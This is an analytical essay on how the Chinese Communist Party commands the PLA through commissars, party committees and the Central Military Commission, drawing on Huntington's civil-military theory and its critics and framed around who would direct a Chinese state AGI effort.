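# Party control of the Chinese army, military-civil fusion and the command of a Chinese state AGI effort

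## Two ways for civilians to control an army

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, and the country's armed forces belong to it. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is a party army, which by rule owes its loyalty to the party and not to the Chinese state. The Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, commands the PLA. On paper the party and the state each have a CMC, but the same people staff both, as Lomeli points out in *From party-army to civil-military in China*.

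Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research and economic activity so that each sector can use the other's resources. It matters here because private companies do much of China's work on artificial intelligence. How much of that work the army can draw on is disputed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their decisions, and some of those people stall or refuse. A government with AGI might need far fewer people.

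There is little direct evidence about who would give the orders if the Chinese state built AGI, or who could refuse or stop them. The closest evidence is how the party commands the armed force it already has. Writers on that subject often start from a distinction that the American political scientist Samuel Huntington drew in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), even when they go on to reject it.

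### Huntington's argument

A country needs an army strong enough to beat its enemies, but an army that strong can also seize power at home. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, describes the problem as how to have an army that is able to do anything civilians ask but willing to do only what they authorise.

Huntington thought that two pressures shape every army: the threats the country faces, which he called the functional imperative, and the ideas and institutions that dominate at home, which he called the societal imperative. For most of its history, the United States avoided the conflict between them by keeping its army tiny except in wartime. Atkinson (2023) explains in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals* that the Cold War ended this because the Soviet threat was constant and missiles could cross oceans. The country now had to maintain a large army in peacetime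 and needed some other way to keep it obedient.

His answer begins with the claim that the modern officer is a professional in the same sense as a doctor or a lawyer. NDU Press (2017) lists the three marks of a profession that he used: expertise, responsibility and corporateness. The officer's expertise is the management of violence. His responsibility is to use that skill for society, which is his client, and not for himself. Corporateness means that officers form a body with its own standards and its own sense of who belongs. (Huntington had only officers in mind. Enlisted soldiers did not count.)

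Huntington derived a division of labour from this. An earlier monograph by Atkinson, *The Limits of Military Officers’ Duty to Obey Civilian Orders* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2015), sets out the reasoning as two syllogisms that share the premise that the less competent should defer to the more competent. Officers know more about military means, so civilians should defer to them there, and officers should defer on the ends of policy, which civilians know more about. The second syllogism needs more defence than the first. Huntington argued that politics has no agreed standard by which a general could prove his judgement better than a minister's, so the general has to take the minister's superior political wisdom as given.

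Mackubin Owens, in the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* (2007), describes objective control as a bargain. Civilians let officers run military affairs, and in return the officers stay out of politics and serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". The officers' autonomy covers operations and tactics, while civilians decide policy and grand strategy.

Under subjective control, civilians secure the army's obedience by making it resemble themselves. In Huntington's phrase, the army becomes the "mirror of the state", whereas objective control would make it the state's tool. But he saw that civilians are many groups with conflicting interests, so when someone demands more civilian control, that usually means more control for their own group.

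Huntington sorted the historical cases by the kind of group involved. Sometimes it was an institution of government. In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England the Crown controlled the forces, and its opponents in Parliament made civilian control their slogan, although the king was as much a civilian as they were. Sometimes it was a social class, as when the European aristocracy and the middle classes fought over who should supply the officers. And sometimes it was a constitutional form, where people assume that only their own system, whether democratic, fascist or communist, truly controls its soldiers. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak 2022) adds that Huntington feared the winning group would reshape the army to suit itself, demanding changes that had nothing to do with security. Huntington's examples from twentieth-century dictatorships included party armies, rival forces set up to watch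 the regular one, and political commissars with a separate chain of command.

Huntington thought that only objective control could give both security and obedience. Under subjective control, he argued, the two trade off. Anything a ruling group does to make the army more like itself makes the army less fit to fight, and the group's rivals have every reason to court the officers too. Under objective control, professionalism produces both security and obedience. An officer who rises by a skill that his peers judge fights better and has little to gain from party quarrels. Huntington concluded that objective control reduces the army's power over all civilian groups to the lowest possible level and makes military security most likely. This bold claim depends almost entirely on how professionalism changes the way an officer thinks.

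### One order, two armies

Suppose that a month before an election, the defence minister orders a general who commands a region to lend transport aircraft and an honour guard to the ruling party's rallies. Suppose too that the order is lawful, as the example requires, although many countries forbid such orders. The order serves no military purpose, puts nobody in danger and helps only the ruling party.

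Under objective control, an order to fly a party's supporters to a rally brings two of the general's professional duties into conflict. Huntington wanted officers to be "politically sterile and neutral", but he also wanted them to obey whoever holds legitimate authority. His book leaves little doubt that obedience comes first here. He allowed an officer to disobey a civilian order that is absurd by military standards and has no political side, such as Hitler deciding whether battalions in combat should advance or retreat. The rally order is political, so the exception does not cover it. If the general doubts that the order is lawful, he should get a ruling from the judges and accept it. If it merely offends his conscience, Huntington expected him to obey in all but extreme cases. He can advise against the order and warn that it will reduce public trust in the army, but he must then lend the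 aircraft, and do the same for the opposition if it wins and gives the same order.

A general under one party's subjective control has no such trouble, because he sees the order's benefit to the party as a reason to carry it out well. If he refused in the name of neutrality, his superiors would treat the refusal as disloyalty and neutrality itself as a kind of opposition.

So far both generals have done the same thing. They might differ if the party lost an election and the new government lawfully ordered them to guard the handover. The first general would obey as before. The second owes his position and his loyalty to the departing party, and he might well ask its leaders first. The two systems look alike from outside as long as the same people run the party and the government, as they have in China since 1949. The PLA's decades of obedience are therefore weak evidence of what it would do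 if different people ran the two.

Real officers have faced the first general's dilemma. Risa Brooks's *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) collects American cases from Donald Trump's first term. In 2017 he urged service members to lobby Congress for his legislative programme. In 2019 his staff asked the Navy to keep the name of the USS *John S. McCain*, which recalled a political opponent, out of his sight during a visit to Japan. Brooks argues that officers trained in Huntington's ideas tend to respond to such requests in one of three poor ways: they say nothing, because speaking would be political; they comply, because refusing would be political; or they stall where the public cannot see it. Silence and compliance can both look to voters like support for the president's party.

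### The critics and the replies to them

Huntington relied on professionalism to make officers obey, but Feaver doubted that it was enough. In later work, which Brooks summarises, Feaver treated officers as agents with their own preferences and found that during the Cold War professionalism did not stop them from shirking or working against policies they disliked. Politicians monitored them, which would have been unnecessary if Huntington's division of labour had held.

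Huntington also predicted that a liberal society could never build enough military power for a long contest with the Soviet Union unless it became more conservative. The United States stayed liberal, and by Feaver's reckoning became even more individualistic, but it still won the Cold War. Meanwhile, civilians kept meddling in military affairs and the officer corps grew more political, so objective control cannot have produced the victory.

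Owens accepts most of this and still defends the book. He replies that its useful parts are the distinction between civilian and military roles and the importance of professionalism, and that neither depends on the failed forecast. That is reasonable, but he keeps Huntington's vocabulary while giving up much of the book's causal claim, that leaving officers alone makes them obey. The claim is also somewhat circular, because if an army that disobeys is by definition not professional, no coup could ever count against the theory.

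The sociologist Morris Janowitz, who answered Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), objected to isolating officers from society. He thought an officer corps that lived apart from society and despised its values would eventually threaten those values and do its own job worse. He agreed that officers should avoid partisan activity, but he regarded other political roles as unavoidable and sometimes proper. Education and a sense of military honour would have to restrain them.

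Feaver replies that Janowitz relies on professionalism just as Huntington did, though he gives it different content, and so inherits the same weakness. Atkinson offers a second reply on Huntington's behalf when he discusses surveys in which American officers did not hold the conservative outlook that Huntington ascribed to them. Huntington could say that an army still needs those values to function, even if its officers don't hold them. That position is coherent, but no survey could disprove it.

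Canada is closer to a test, because it is a democracy that chose subjective control. Kasurak reviewed 25 writings by serving and retired Canadian officers from 1971 to 2009 and examined the episodes they complained about, including the inquiry into the army's conduct in Somalia and the programmes to make the forces more diverse. Most of the officer corps had accepted objective control as the proper norm, but politicians never adopted it and mostly ignored it. Kasurak finds that this led to problems of the general kind Huntington foresaw, including shirking by the military and its alienation from the society it came from. The study is limited evidence because it covers only one country and Kasurak chose the episodes by his own judgement. It does show that a democracy can use subjective control for decades without a coup.

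Brooks's criticism goes deepest, because she argues that Huntington's norms help to produce the political behavior they forbid. An officer who believes that he is a professional, and that professionals are apolitical, has no reason to examine his own conduct. Her example is the idea that a general should resign in protest when civilians ignore his advice. In surveys of veterans who had held high positions, the share who thought resignation was an appropriate response to an unwise order rose from 28 percent in the late 1990s to 63 percent in 2013. A public resignation is a political act, even if the general doesn't call it one, because it can make a policy so politically damaging to a president that he drops it.

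Her second paradox is that soldiers obey civilian orders, yet the war drifts away from its intended purpose. Officers trained to think of operations as their own sphere see oversight as interference, and civilians who accept the theory stop looking closely.

The third paradox concerns strategy. Huntington pictured civilians setting a goal and officers then offering ways to reach it. Martin Dempsey, as chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the order was nearly the reverse, with elected officials first asking what options they have and then working back to an objective. During the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops. He later said he had asked as a "technician" who needed them for his operational objectives, and that the war itself was the civilians' responsibility. Eliot Cohen's history of wartime leaders similarly describes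 how Lincoln and Churchill routinely interfered in operations and even tactics, because the aims of a war change while soldiers are fighting it.

Brooks replies to part of this herself. Doctors and lawyers may campaign for their clients, but an officer's client is the whole political community, whose deepest interest is that soldiers obey elected civilians. Advocacy that improves the army may still weaken that obedience. One could also object that her surveys mostly show officers departing from Huntington's norm, which might be a reason to teach it better. She would answer that Huntington never explained what counts as political or why it matters, so there is little to teach. Her argument about the surveys seems stronger. But she wants to keep civilian authority and nonpartisan officers, and she credits Huntington's norms with a baseline of both.

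### What objective control leaves alone

Most of these critics ask whether Huntington's officers would obey, but Atkinson asks what happens when they do. Huntington's second syllogism depends on civilians being competent in statecraft, and Atkinson finds almost no argument in the book that they usually are. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot all held legal authority at some point. An officer corps that is ready to serve any legitimate group is ready to serve them too, and Atkinson remarks that this sounds suspiciously like the defence offered at Nuremberg.

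Atkinson proposes making officers guardians of the republic, with a professional duty to disobey civilians who betray the common good. This closes the gap, but it lets generals, who are unelected and command armed force, decide when the common good is at stake. Huntington's purpose was to keep generals from making that decision.

Objective control is therefore a check on the army. It does not limit the civilian who commands the army, and Huntington did not design it to. Where such limits exist, they come from a legislature that can withhold money or refuse to declare war, courts that can rule an order unlawful, and elections that can remove the person giving it. Even in his answer to the general with legal doubts, Huntington assumes there is a judge whose ruling the minister will respect.

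Huntington was uneasy about some of these limits, too. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, an article from the year before the book, he argued that the American Constitution now obstructs civilian control. The president commands the forces, but Congress raises them and pays for them, so generals have to answer to both. Nix (2012) argues in *Samuel P. Huntington and the Political Dimensions of Military Professionalism* that, on Huntington's own account, pure objective control is impossible in the United States because the separation of powers keeps pulling officers into political fights. But the separation of powers also restrains the president, so putting the army under a single master would make it easier to keep out of politics while making that master harder to stop.

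China has come close to full subjective control. *Party-Army Relations in China* (Gilroy, Saunders and Wuthnow, 2021) reports that the party aspires to such control of the PLA and that civilian control rests largely in Xi's hands. Whether Huntington's categories fit a communist army is disputed, but if they do, a more professional and less political PLA would offer little reassurance. An army under objective control would serve Xi's lawful successor as readily as it serves Xi, and a faction would find it harder to use. But it would also carry out any lawful order from the chairman of the CMC, including an order about what to do with AGI.

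## The party's case: control through commissars, committees and the Central Military Commission

The Chinese Communist Party describes its hold on the army as "absolute leadership", rather than in Huntington's terms, and treats it as a source of military strength. In 2020 the party adopted a code of 79 articles on how its organisations in the armed forces should work. Officials of the CMC's Political Work Department explained the code in a question-and-answer text, translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They called absolute leadership the foundation of the PLA and "the soul of a strong army".

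### Why the party wants an army of its own

The doctrine dates from a time when the party had little besides an army. The party formed its Red Army in 1927, after its alliance with the Nationalists broke down, and many of the officers and men had come from Nationalist or warlord forces. *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army* (Li, 2022) explains that party leaders doubted these men's loyalty, so they sent party representatives into the units to watch them. The Bolsheviks had put commissars beside their commanders during the Russian Civil War, and advisers from the Communist International brought the practice to China in the 1920s.

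On 28 and 29 December 1929 a party congress of the Fourth Red Army met at Gutian, in Fujian province, and adopted a resolution by Mao Zedong, part of which attacked "non-proletarian" ideas among the army's party members. According to a summary by Xinhua (2023), China's state news agency, Mao insisted that the Red Army did not exist only to fight. Soldiers also had to spread propaganda, organise and arm the people, and help them set up revolutionary governments and even party organisations. An army can't stay out of politics when much of its work is political. *習近平軍改後共軍黨建之概況* (梁, 2021), a Taiwanese overview of party organisation in the PLA, traces the two institutions that matter most, a party branch in every company and the political commissar, to Gutian.

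In 1938 Mao stated the general rule that the party must control the gun, and never the other way round. The rule followed his more famous remark that political power grows out of the barrel of a gun, and Paltiel, in *Civil-Military Relations in China*, thinks it is at least as important. The remark explains the rule, because if armed force decides who rules, a party that leaves its soldiers to a neutral general staff has given away the basis of its power.

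The party's case for controlling the army draws much of its force from Chinese history before 1949. The revolution of 1911 began as a series of mutinies. Yuan Shikai, who had the strongest army, became president, and a large foreign loan in 1913 freed him and his soldiers from any dependence on the new constitution. From then until 1949, governments rose and fell by military force. A defender of party control can fairly ask when a Chinese republic ever had an army that belonged to the state and stayed out of politics. Paltiel draws a different lesson from these events. Under the dynasties, civil officials usually got the upper hand over the generals within a generation, and he thinks this was because the court depended on officials to raise taxes. Yuan's loan broke that dependence. Paltiel's account suggests that control of the budget, as well as a party army, can curb warlords.

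The party's modern example of why it must control the army is the Soviet Union. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet leaders, including the defence minister, tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow. The troops never stormed the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin led the resistance. The attempt collapsed in three days, and by November Yeltsin had banned the Communist Party in Russia. In December 2012, a month after he became party leader, Xi Jinping spoke to officials in Guangdong. According to notes that leaked soon afterwards, he said the Soviet party had fallen partly because reformers disarmed it by cutting the army's ties to it.

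The Soviet example is weaker evidence than the party claims. Most Soviet officers in 1991 were party members, and political officers still served beside them. The Chinese party could answer that Soviet political officers had ranked below commanders since 1942, and that Mikhail Gorbachev had given up the Soviet party's constitutional monopoly on power in 1990, so soldiers no longer knew whom to obey. That answer is fair, but it means the army's loyalty depended on what was happening among the party's leaders, which commissars do not control.

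The party also rejects calls to "nationalise" the army, meaning to make it answer to the state alone. It sees them as calls to end party rule, which is reasonable, since the change would matter mainly if the party lost power. In *2010年共軍修頒「政工條例」之研究*, the Taiwanese officer 陳 (2011) interprets the party's 2010 revision of the army's Political Work Regulations partly as an attempt to counter such calls. He predicts that they will continue until the party finds a convincing answer.

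In 2014 Xi held a conference on the army's political work at Gutian, where the doctrine of party control originated. Mulvenon (2022) records that he later said the conference began the restoration of the army's "glorious tradition". When the Politburo, the party's top leadership, discussed the new code in June 2020, it linked party leadership of the army to the long-term stability of the party and the country, according to Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议 习近平主持* (2020).

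The doctrine appears in the oath that recruits must swear within 90 days of enlisting. The text is in the Central Military Commission's *中国人民解放军内务条令（试行）* (2018), the PLA's interior service regulations. The recruit first promises to obey the leadership of the Communist Party, then to serve the people and obey orders, and finally to defend the motherland to the death. Elsewhere, the regulations list the army's loyalties in the order party, socialism, motherland, people, although they also state that the army's only purpose is to serve the people.

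The party sees no conflict between the army's loyalty to the party and its loyalty to the people, because it claims to represent the people. Gilroy and colleagues do see one, and they name political unrest inside China, along with a major war, as the hardest test of party control, because soldiers might have to choose between the people and the party. In June 1989 the party sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing and stayed in power. Its case for absolute leadership is strong if its interests are the same as the people's, but it permits no contested national election that could show whether they are.

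### Committees, commanders and commissars

Each PLA unit at regiment level or above has a party committee that makes its major decisions. A standing committee of about five or six leading members does the daily work. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) lists the committee's subjects as military affairs, political work, personnel readiness and logistics, which together cover nearly all of a unit's work. Members discuss a question as nominal equals and then vote. The commissar is usually the committee's secretary and the commander his deputy, though Li notes that a more senior commander sometimes becomes secretary.

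The party calls this arrangement the fundamental system of its leadership over the army, according to The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'*. The official formula is that the commanding officers divide the responsibilities among themselves under the unified collective leadership of the party committee. This means the committee decides as a group, and individual officers carry out its decision and answer for the result.

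The commissar holds the same grade as the commander and can co-sign his orders. Under the 2018 regulations, a brigade's commander and commissar are both chiefs of everyone in the brigade and are jointly responsible for all its work. The commander has primary responsibility for military work, including readiness, training, administration and command in battle, and the commissar has primary responsibility for political work.

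The commissar has a political department for "political work", with sections for party organisation, personnel, education, public relations, discipline, and political intelligence and warfare. Lim adds that commissars look after morale and welfare, jobs that sergeants do in Western armies. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army study, describes two rating chains, in which senior commanders assess commanders and senior political officers assess political officers, while the commissar reports separately on the commander's loyalty. Lim believes that the commissar also comments to the commander's superior on how well he performs. If Lim is right, the commander has more reason to give way to the commissar, because his career depends partly on the commissar's opinion. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the commissar's exact duties are in the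 army's Political Work Regulations, and the party had not published the full text of the latest revision when 陳 and 莊 (2021) examined it in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」*.

Today's political officers wear uniform and many began on the command track, so the image of a commissar as a civilian sent in to spy on soldiers is out of date. The navy requires its commissars to study naval operations and pass examinations, and since mid-2018 it has let them serve as "mission commanders", a title once reserved for military commanders. A 2021 analysis that Lim cites found that, among past air force commissars, five had held senior commands before taking the job and three went on to command the air force.

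Some scholars go further and argue that commissars have always been junior partners in practice, since commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees. Lim thinks the evidence is uncertain and cites a scene from *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the navy co-produced. A ship's captain must choose between waiting for marines who are out of contact ashore and sailing farther out to protect the civilians aboard. The commissar takes him aside, reminds him of the political importance of the civilians' safety, and leaves the decision to him. The scene shows how the navy would like the relationship to look, but it is poor evidence of how real officers settle disagreements.

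Below the regiment, battalions and companies have political instructors in place of commissars, and platoons have party small groups. The CCP Central Committee's *中共中央印发《中国共产党支部工作条例（试行）》* (2019), the party's rules for its branches, requires a company with three or more full party members to form a branch and normally limits a branch to 50 members. 陳's *共軍訂頒「中國共產黨軍隊支部工作條例」之探究* dates the first regulations specifically for army branches to December 2005. Those regulations apply the brigade's principle to the company, whose two chiefs work under the collective leadership of the branch.

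The party tries to have an organisation in every unit, even temporary ones. The 2020 code has rules for party bodies in theatres (the regional joint commands), units of uncertain grade and temporary formations. China Information News (2026) describes a naval escort force off Somalia whose temporary party committee keeps up political education at sea.

The committees' strongest hold on an officer is their power over his career. T2COM compares the PLA with the American army, where a commander can promote enlisted soldiers up to sergeant and officers up to first lieutenant, and a central selection system handles higher ranks. In the PLA, the commander only recommends promotions. The political officer and the party committee, whose job includes judging an officer's politics, must approve them, and the political side also keeps the personnel files.

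This gives those people the chance to sell appointments. Rules from July 2025 order political cadres to resist favouritism and nepotism in choosing officers. The Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* takes the rules as a sign that He Weidong and Miao Hua, two senior officers whom Xi purged, had lost his trust partly over personnel matters. Miao had run the department in charge of political work.

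### Two decisions in one brigade

The commander of a ground forces brigade might want to spend next autumn training at a distant range, which is not an urgent matter. His staff drafts the plan and the party committee reviews it. The commissar then approves it on the party's behalf, and the commander gives the final approval. If the committee votes instead to train closer to home, the brigade does so, because the commander and commissar must both accept the vote as final.

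A deadlock between the two chiefs is a harder case. T2COM reports that major decisions require their consensus, and Lim finds no clear mechanism for resolving a disagreement. A vote might settle the matter formally but leave the brigade's commander to lead an exercise he opposed. Otherwise the brigade would probably refer the dispute to its superiors, since the 2018 regulations require a unit to consult them on any question it lacks the authority or means to settle.

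Once the plan has passed, the commander runs the move and the training, while the commissar keeps up morale and runs political education. Each answers for his own part, and neither can claim that the decision was his alone. If the commander also wants to promote a lieutenant who did well at the range, he must make a separate recommendation, and the commissar and the committee must agree to it.

Suppose shooting breaks out on a border during the exercise. The theatre headquarters orders the brigade to move there within the hour, bypassing the group army, the headquarters between them. The regulations allow a superior to skip a level in an urgent case if he informs the officer he has skipped. The brigade commander must obey at once, without a committee vote on whether to go, and report to his direct superior at the same time or as soon as he can. If he thinks the order doesn't fit the facts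 on the ground, he may suggest a change, but he must keep carrying it out until his superior alters it.

Halfway there a landslide blocks the road and the radios fail. The commander can't carry out the order as given or reach anyone who could change it. In that case the regulations tell him to act on his own judgement, guided by his superior's general intent, and to report quickly to headquarters afterwards. Li adds that the party lets him command as circumstances require in a crisis or war without calling the party committee. He must later tell the committee, whose secretary is his own commissar, how he used that authority and what came of it.

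Unlike Li, T2COM extends the right to act alone to the commissar, subject to the committee's later review. If the commander is killed, the commissar or a deputy commander takes over, and T2COM expects the choice to depend on their personalities and experience. Lim gives an example from March 1988, when the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced its captain and directed the fighting against Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef.

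The procedure for orders in this example follows the 2018 text. Xinhua's *Xi signs orders to revise military rules* (2025) reports that a revision took effect on 1 April 2025. The revision may have changed the wording.

Lim points out that "emergency" is ambiguous. The ambiguity gives a cautious commander reason to call a meeting while he still can and a bold one reason not to. The articles on obedience allow a subordinate to object that an order does not match conditions, but they make no exception for unlawful orders. Huntington's general could at least ask for a judge's ruling. The party committee limits what a brigade commander can do on his own initiative, but it does very little to limit the headquarters above him, whose orders it exists to carry out.

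### What the system costs, and the party's reply

The obvious drawback of the system is delay. Erickson (2009) credits it with keeping political consensus and avoiding rash decisions, but he sees two problems for modern war. Committees sometimes make it hard to divide responsibility clearly, and it may be hard to tell which decisions are important enough to send to one. Either problem could slow a deployment or the troops' reactions once they arrive. T2COM made much the same criticism sixteen years later and suggested that American forces might exploit this weakness by causing confusion in committee decision-making or by setting commanders and commissars against each other.

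Other drawbacks are harder to measure. Lim lists conflicting orders, subordinates who take sides, and officers who go along with a colleague against their own judgement to keep harmony. A commander who knows that a political officer is watching may also take fewer risks. Gilroy and colleagues write that training and political education compete for time, and that a more professional officer corps would spend more of it on training and less on political study.

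Chinese leaders share some of these worries. NGAUS's *China's Military May Discard Its Rigid Command Structure*, a summary of a report by the RAND research institute, describes their long-standing concern that rigid, over-centralised command, unrealistic training and corruption weaken the army.

The party replies that committees and commissars make the army fight better. Officials of the Political Work Department quote Xi as saying that party-building should be an "enhancer and power amplifier" of combat effectiveness. The 2020 code makes preparing for war a main duty of party organisations, and PLA Daily (2021), the army's newspaper, told them to treat it as a political responsibility. On this view, a committee that holds many meetings but neglects training has failed at party work. Political education is also supposed to give soldiers the courage to keep fighting.

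The party has also tried to reduce the burden. The service regulations that took effect in 2025 limit administrative meetings, record-keeping and signed pledges, according to Huanqiu's *新修订的共同条令有14个主要改点*. These limits suggest that paperwork and meetings were taking up too much time. According to the Jamestown Foundation's analysis of the July 2025 rules, having more political officers near the front is an advantage because a unit with two trained leaders still has one if the other is killed.

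Lim, a major in the Singapore Army with no need to defend the PLA, makes the best general defence. He argues that most military decisions are not urgent and that Western commanders already consult their staffs. American commanders also accept limits from military lawyers and from diplomats attached to their headquarters. A second chief with political authority might have helped in Vietnam or the Middle East, where American forces won battles without achieving the political aim. But Lim says he is defending a hypothetical commissar system. His ideal political officer would rank below the commander and would not enforce the party line, whereas the PLA's commissar is the commander's equal and does enforce it.

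Neither side has much evidence from combat, because the PLA has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The critics may be judging the system by the wrong standard. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) quotes RAND researchers' conclusion that the PLA's first responsibility is to keep the party in power. A leadership with that priority could rationally accept a slower army in return for a more obedient one.

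### The Central Military Commission after the reform

The CMC is at the top of the system. The party's Central Committee chooses one of its two nominal versions, and the legislature elects the other. China also has a Ministry of National Defence, but Erickson describes it as a body with no independent authority that deals with foreign armed forces.

Until 2016 four general departments, responsible for staff work, politics, logistics and armaments, stood between the CMC and the troops. Xi believed that they had become a power of their own and a major centre of corruption, so he dissolved them. This was part of a reform he launched in December 2015, which also cut 300,000 personnel. In *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, Lafferty quotes others who call the reform the most ambitious restructuring since 1949.

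Fifteen smaller bodies inside the CMC took over the work. Seven are departments: the General Office, Joint Staff, Political Work, Logistic Support, Equipment Development, Training and Administration, and National Defence Mobilisation. Three are commissions, for discipline inspection, political and legal affairs, and science and technology. Five are offices, for strategic planning, reform, international cooperation, audit and general administration. Li stresses that the successors of the general departments can no longer issue operational orders to the troops. 潘 (2016), in *共軍深化改革對政治工作發展之探討*, similarly describes the new Political Work Department as a body that advises, executes and serves under the CMC's leadership.

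The reform also split command into two chains. Xi's slogan was that the CMC manages the whole, the theatres fight and the services build. Operational orders run from the CMC to the theatre commands and on to the troops. Orders about training, equipment and administration run from the CMC through the army, navy and other services. The service heads lost their place in the operational chain but kept high rank, level with the top three CMC departments according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*.

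Before this, regional commanders both administered their forces and led them in war, and Li reports that they could behave like lords of their own estates. Now theatre commanders lead the forces in a crisis, while service chiefs train and equip them. A general who wanted to use troops for his own purposes would need help from the other chain. The two chains meet only at the CMC, so the arrangement does not protect against the CMC itself.

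Xi's changes to inspection addressed a flaw in the commissar system that Li considers basic. The political officers in a unit report to that unit's own commanding officers and get professional guidance from political departments higher up in the PLA. No civilian party office supervises them, though many outsiders think of commissars as the civilian party's agents in the army. The PLA recruits, pays and promotes them, so a commissar who wants to advance does better by reporting success alongside his commander than by exposing failure. Li borrows the explanation from the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that inspectors work half-heartedly unless they have separate careers that reward them for finding faults. Investigators in Xi's anti-corruption campaign caught as many political officers as military, logistics or armament officers, which supports the point.

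Xi took the inspectors out of the political departments. The CMC's Discipline Inspection Commission enforces party discipline, and its Political and Legal Affairs Commission oversees criminal investigators, prosecutors and military courts. Each has its own reporting chain, which leads directly to the CMC's chairman. 陳's *共軍總政治部與軍委政治工作部編組之比較研究* compares the old General Political Department, which had held all these powers, to a player who is also the referee. In 2014 Xi also moved the army's audit office from the logistics department, whose spending it checked, to directly under the CMC. The CMC also sends teams to inspect units. It revised the rules for these inspections with effect from February 2025, according to PLA Daily's *中央军委印发新修订的《中国共产党军队巡视工作规定》* (2025).

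These inspectors are independent of the generals they inspect, which should make them more effective. They are not independent of the chairman.

The CMC also gained power at the expense of the civilian government. Under the National Defence Law of 1997, the State Council, China's cabinet, set principles and policies for building the country's defences and shared the leadership of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security. In December 2020 the legislature's standing committee revised the law, keeping the cabinet's power to make relevant policies and regulations but removing the reference to setting principles. The revision also removed the cabinet's share in leading the armed police, which the party had already put under the CMC's sole command in 2018. The cabinet still manages defence research and production, defence spending and economic mobilisation, so a large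 military technology programme would normally involve ministries that the CMC does not run.

Inside the CMC one rule outranks the others. Under the chairman responsibility system, the chairman is responsible for all of the commission's work, leads and commands the country's armed forces, and decides every major question of defence and army-building. The rule goes back to the state constitution of 1982. Li writes that it fell into neglect under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, and that Xi revived it, so that all major PLA organisations must now report important matters to the chairman and leave important decisions to him. The 2020 code gives the rule a section of its own, and the Political Work Department's officials place it at the highest level of the party's whole system for leading the army. (On paper the state chairman is also responsible to the national legislature.)

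The same code lists collective leadership among the army's organisational principles, and Lim counts the CMC as the army's highest party committee. But under the chairman responsibility system, the CMC's chairman can decide a major question even if every other member disagrees. A commissar who chairs a brigade's standing committee, by contrast, has one vote among five or six and must accept the result if he loses.

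## The case that the army is a profession with interests of its own

The CMC's chairman can decide only the questions he knows about, and he depends on officers to tell him. Several scholars of the PLA start from that dependence. They agree that the army is loyal to the party, but they think "subjective control" is a poor description of the relationship, because the term suggests that the party has made its officers think as it does. In their view, officers have their own expertise, careers and wishes, and the party has to bargain with them or watch them.

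### From one elite to two

These scholars were revising an older view that had already rejected Huntington's framework. In *The Party in Uniform*, Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982) argued that the usual question, how civilians keep soldiers obedient, assumes two separate groups. In a communist state almost every senior officer is a party member, often a high-ranking one. He represents the party and the army to each other, and they thought it made no sense to ask which of the two he represents. Serious disputes therefore take place inside the party, between factions that each include some generals.

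They described three forms this relationship can take. In a coalition, party and army are distinct organisations that cooperate for mutual benefit, as in the Soviet Union under Brezhnev. In symbiosis, they depend on each other to survive, and their leaders move back and forth between military and civilian posts. In fusion, the army does the party's job as well as its own. Cuba was their example, because guerrillas took power there in 1959 and founded the Communist Party only in 1965. They classed China as symbiotic, since the party and the army had grown up together in a long guerrilla war in which the army governed the territory it captured. Symbiosis still allowed conflict, and World Politics Review describes the Mao years as a struggle among a few factions, each with its own politicians and generals from the same pre-1949 guerrilla bases or field armies.

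Perlmutter and LeoGrande expected symbiosis to give way to coalition as armies became more professional and their weapons more complex. Civilian leaders who can't acquire the knowledge these weapons require have to leave more to the officers who have it. But their article also contains a counterexample, because Stalin came close to destroying the Soviet officer corps in the same years that the Soviet forces modernised.

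Twenty years later, Shambaugh (2002) argued in *Civil-Military Relations in China: Party-Army or National Military?* that the single Chinese elite had split in two, a change he called "bifurcation". None of the senior party leaders at the time had served in the military, and only two of the top generals had much experience of high politics. Mattis (2015) dates the change to the late 1980s. Until 1987, every Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the party, had included at least one serving general. The only general to sit on it after that was Liu Huaqing, from 1992 to 1997. Shambaugh also found that officers below the top ranks rose on professional merit and that political study, which used to fill about 30 percent of their time, had given way to training.

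Shambaugh also thought that the state was gaining authority over the army at the party's expense. The National Defence Law of 1997 mentions the state 39 times and the party's leadership of the armed forces in only one article. Evidence from inside the army gave his view less support. After the law passed, the army's National Defence University published a textbook on political work, which taught that the party could never share its authority over the military. When Shambaugh asked officers whether they answered to the party or the state, some looked puzzled. One replied that of course the PLA was loyal to the party, since the party ruled the country and the PLA defended it.

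Later events have weakened this part of Shambaugh's argument. The 2020 revision of the same law reduced the cabinet's role, and Xi has revived the political work that Shambaugh saw declining. The separation of careers has lasted better, though Xi is a partial exception, because he served in uniform around 1980 as secretary to a senior defence official. But separate careers do not make the army hostile to the party, and may even make it less of a threat. World Politics Review points out that a politician who no longer shares a network with the generals will find it harder to recruit them for a power struggle.

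The party may also be able to leave officers alone because they already agree with it. In *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, Herspring (1999) found that subjective control fit the Soviet army of the early 1920s. As Soviet officers absorbed the regime's values, their relations with the political apparatus grew closer, and the party relied increasingly on what Huntington called objective control. In East Germany, political officers and commanders had never been as hostile to each other as Huntington's theory implied. Herspring concluded that subjective control can turn into objective control over time.

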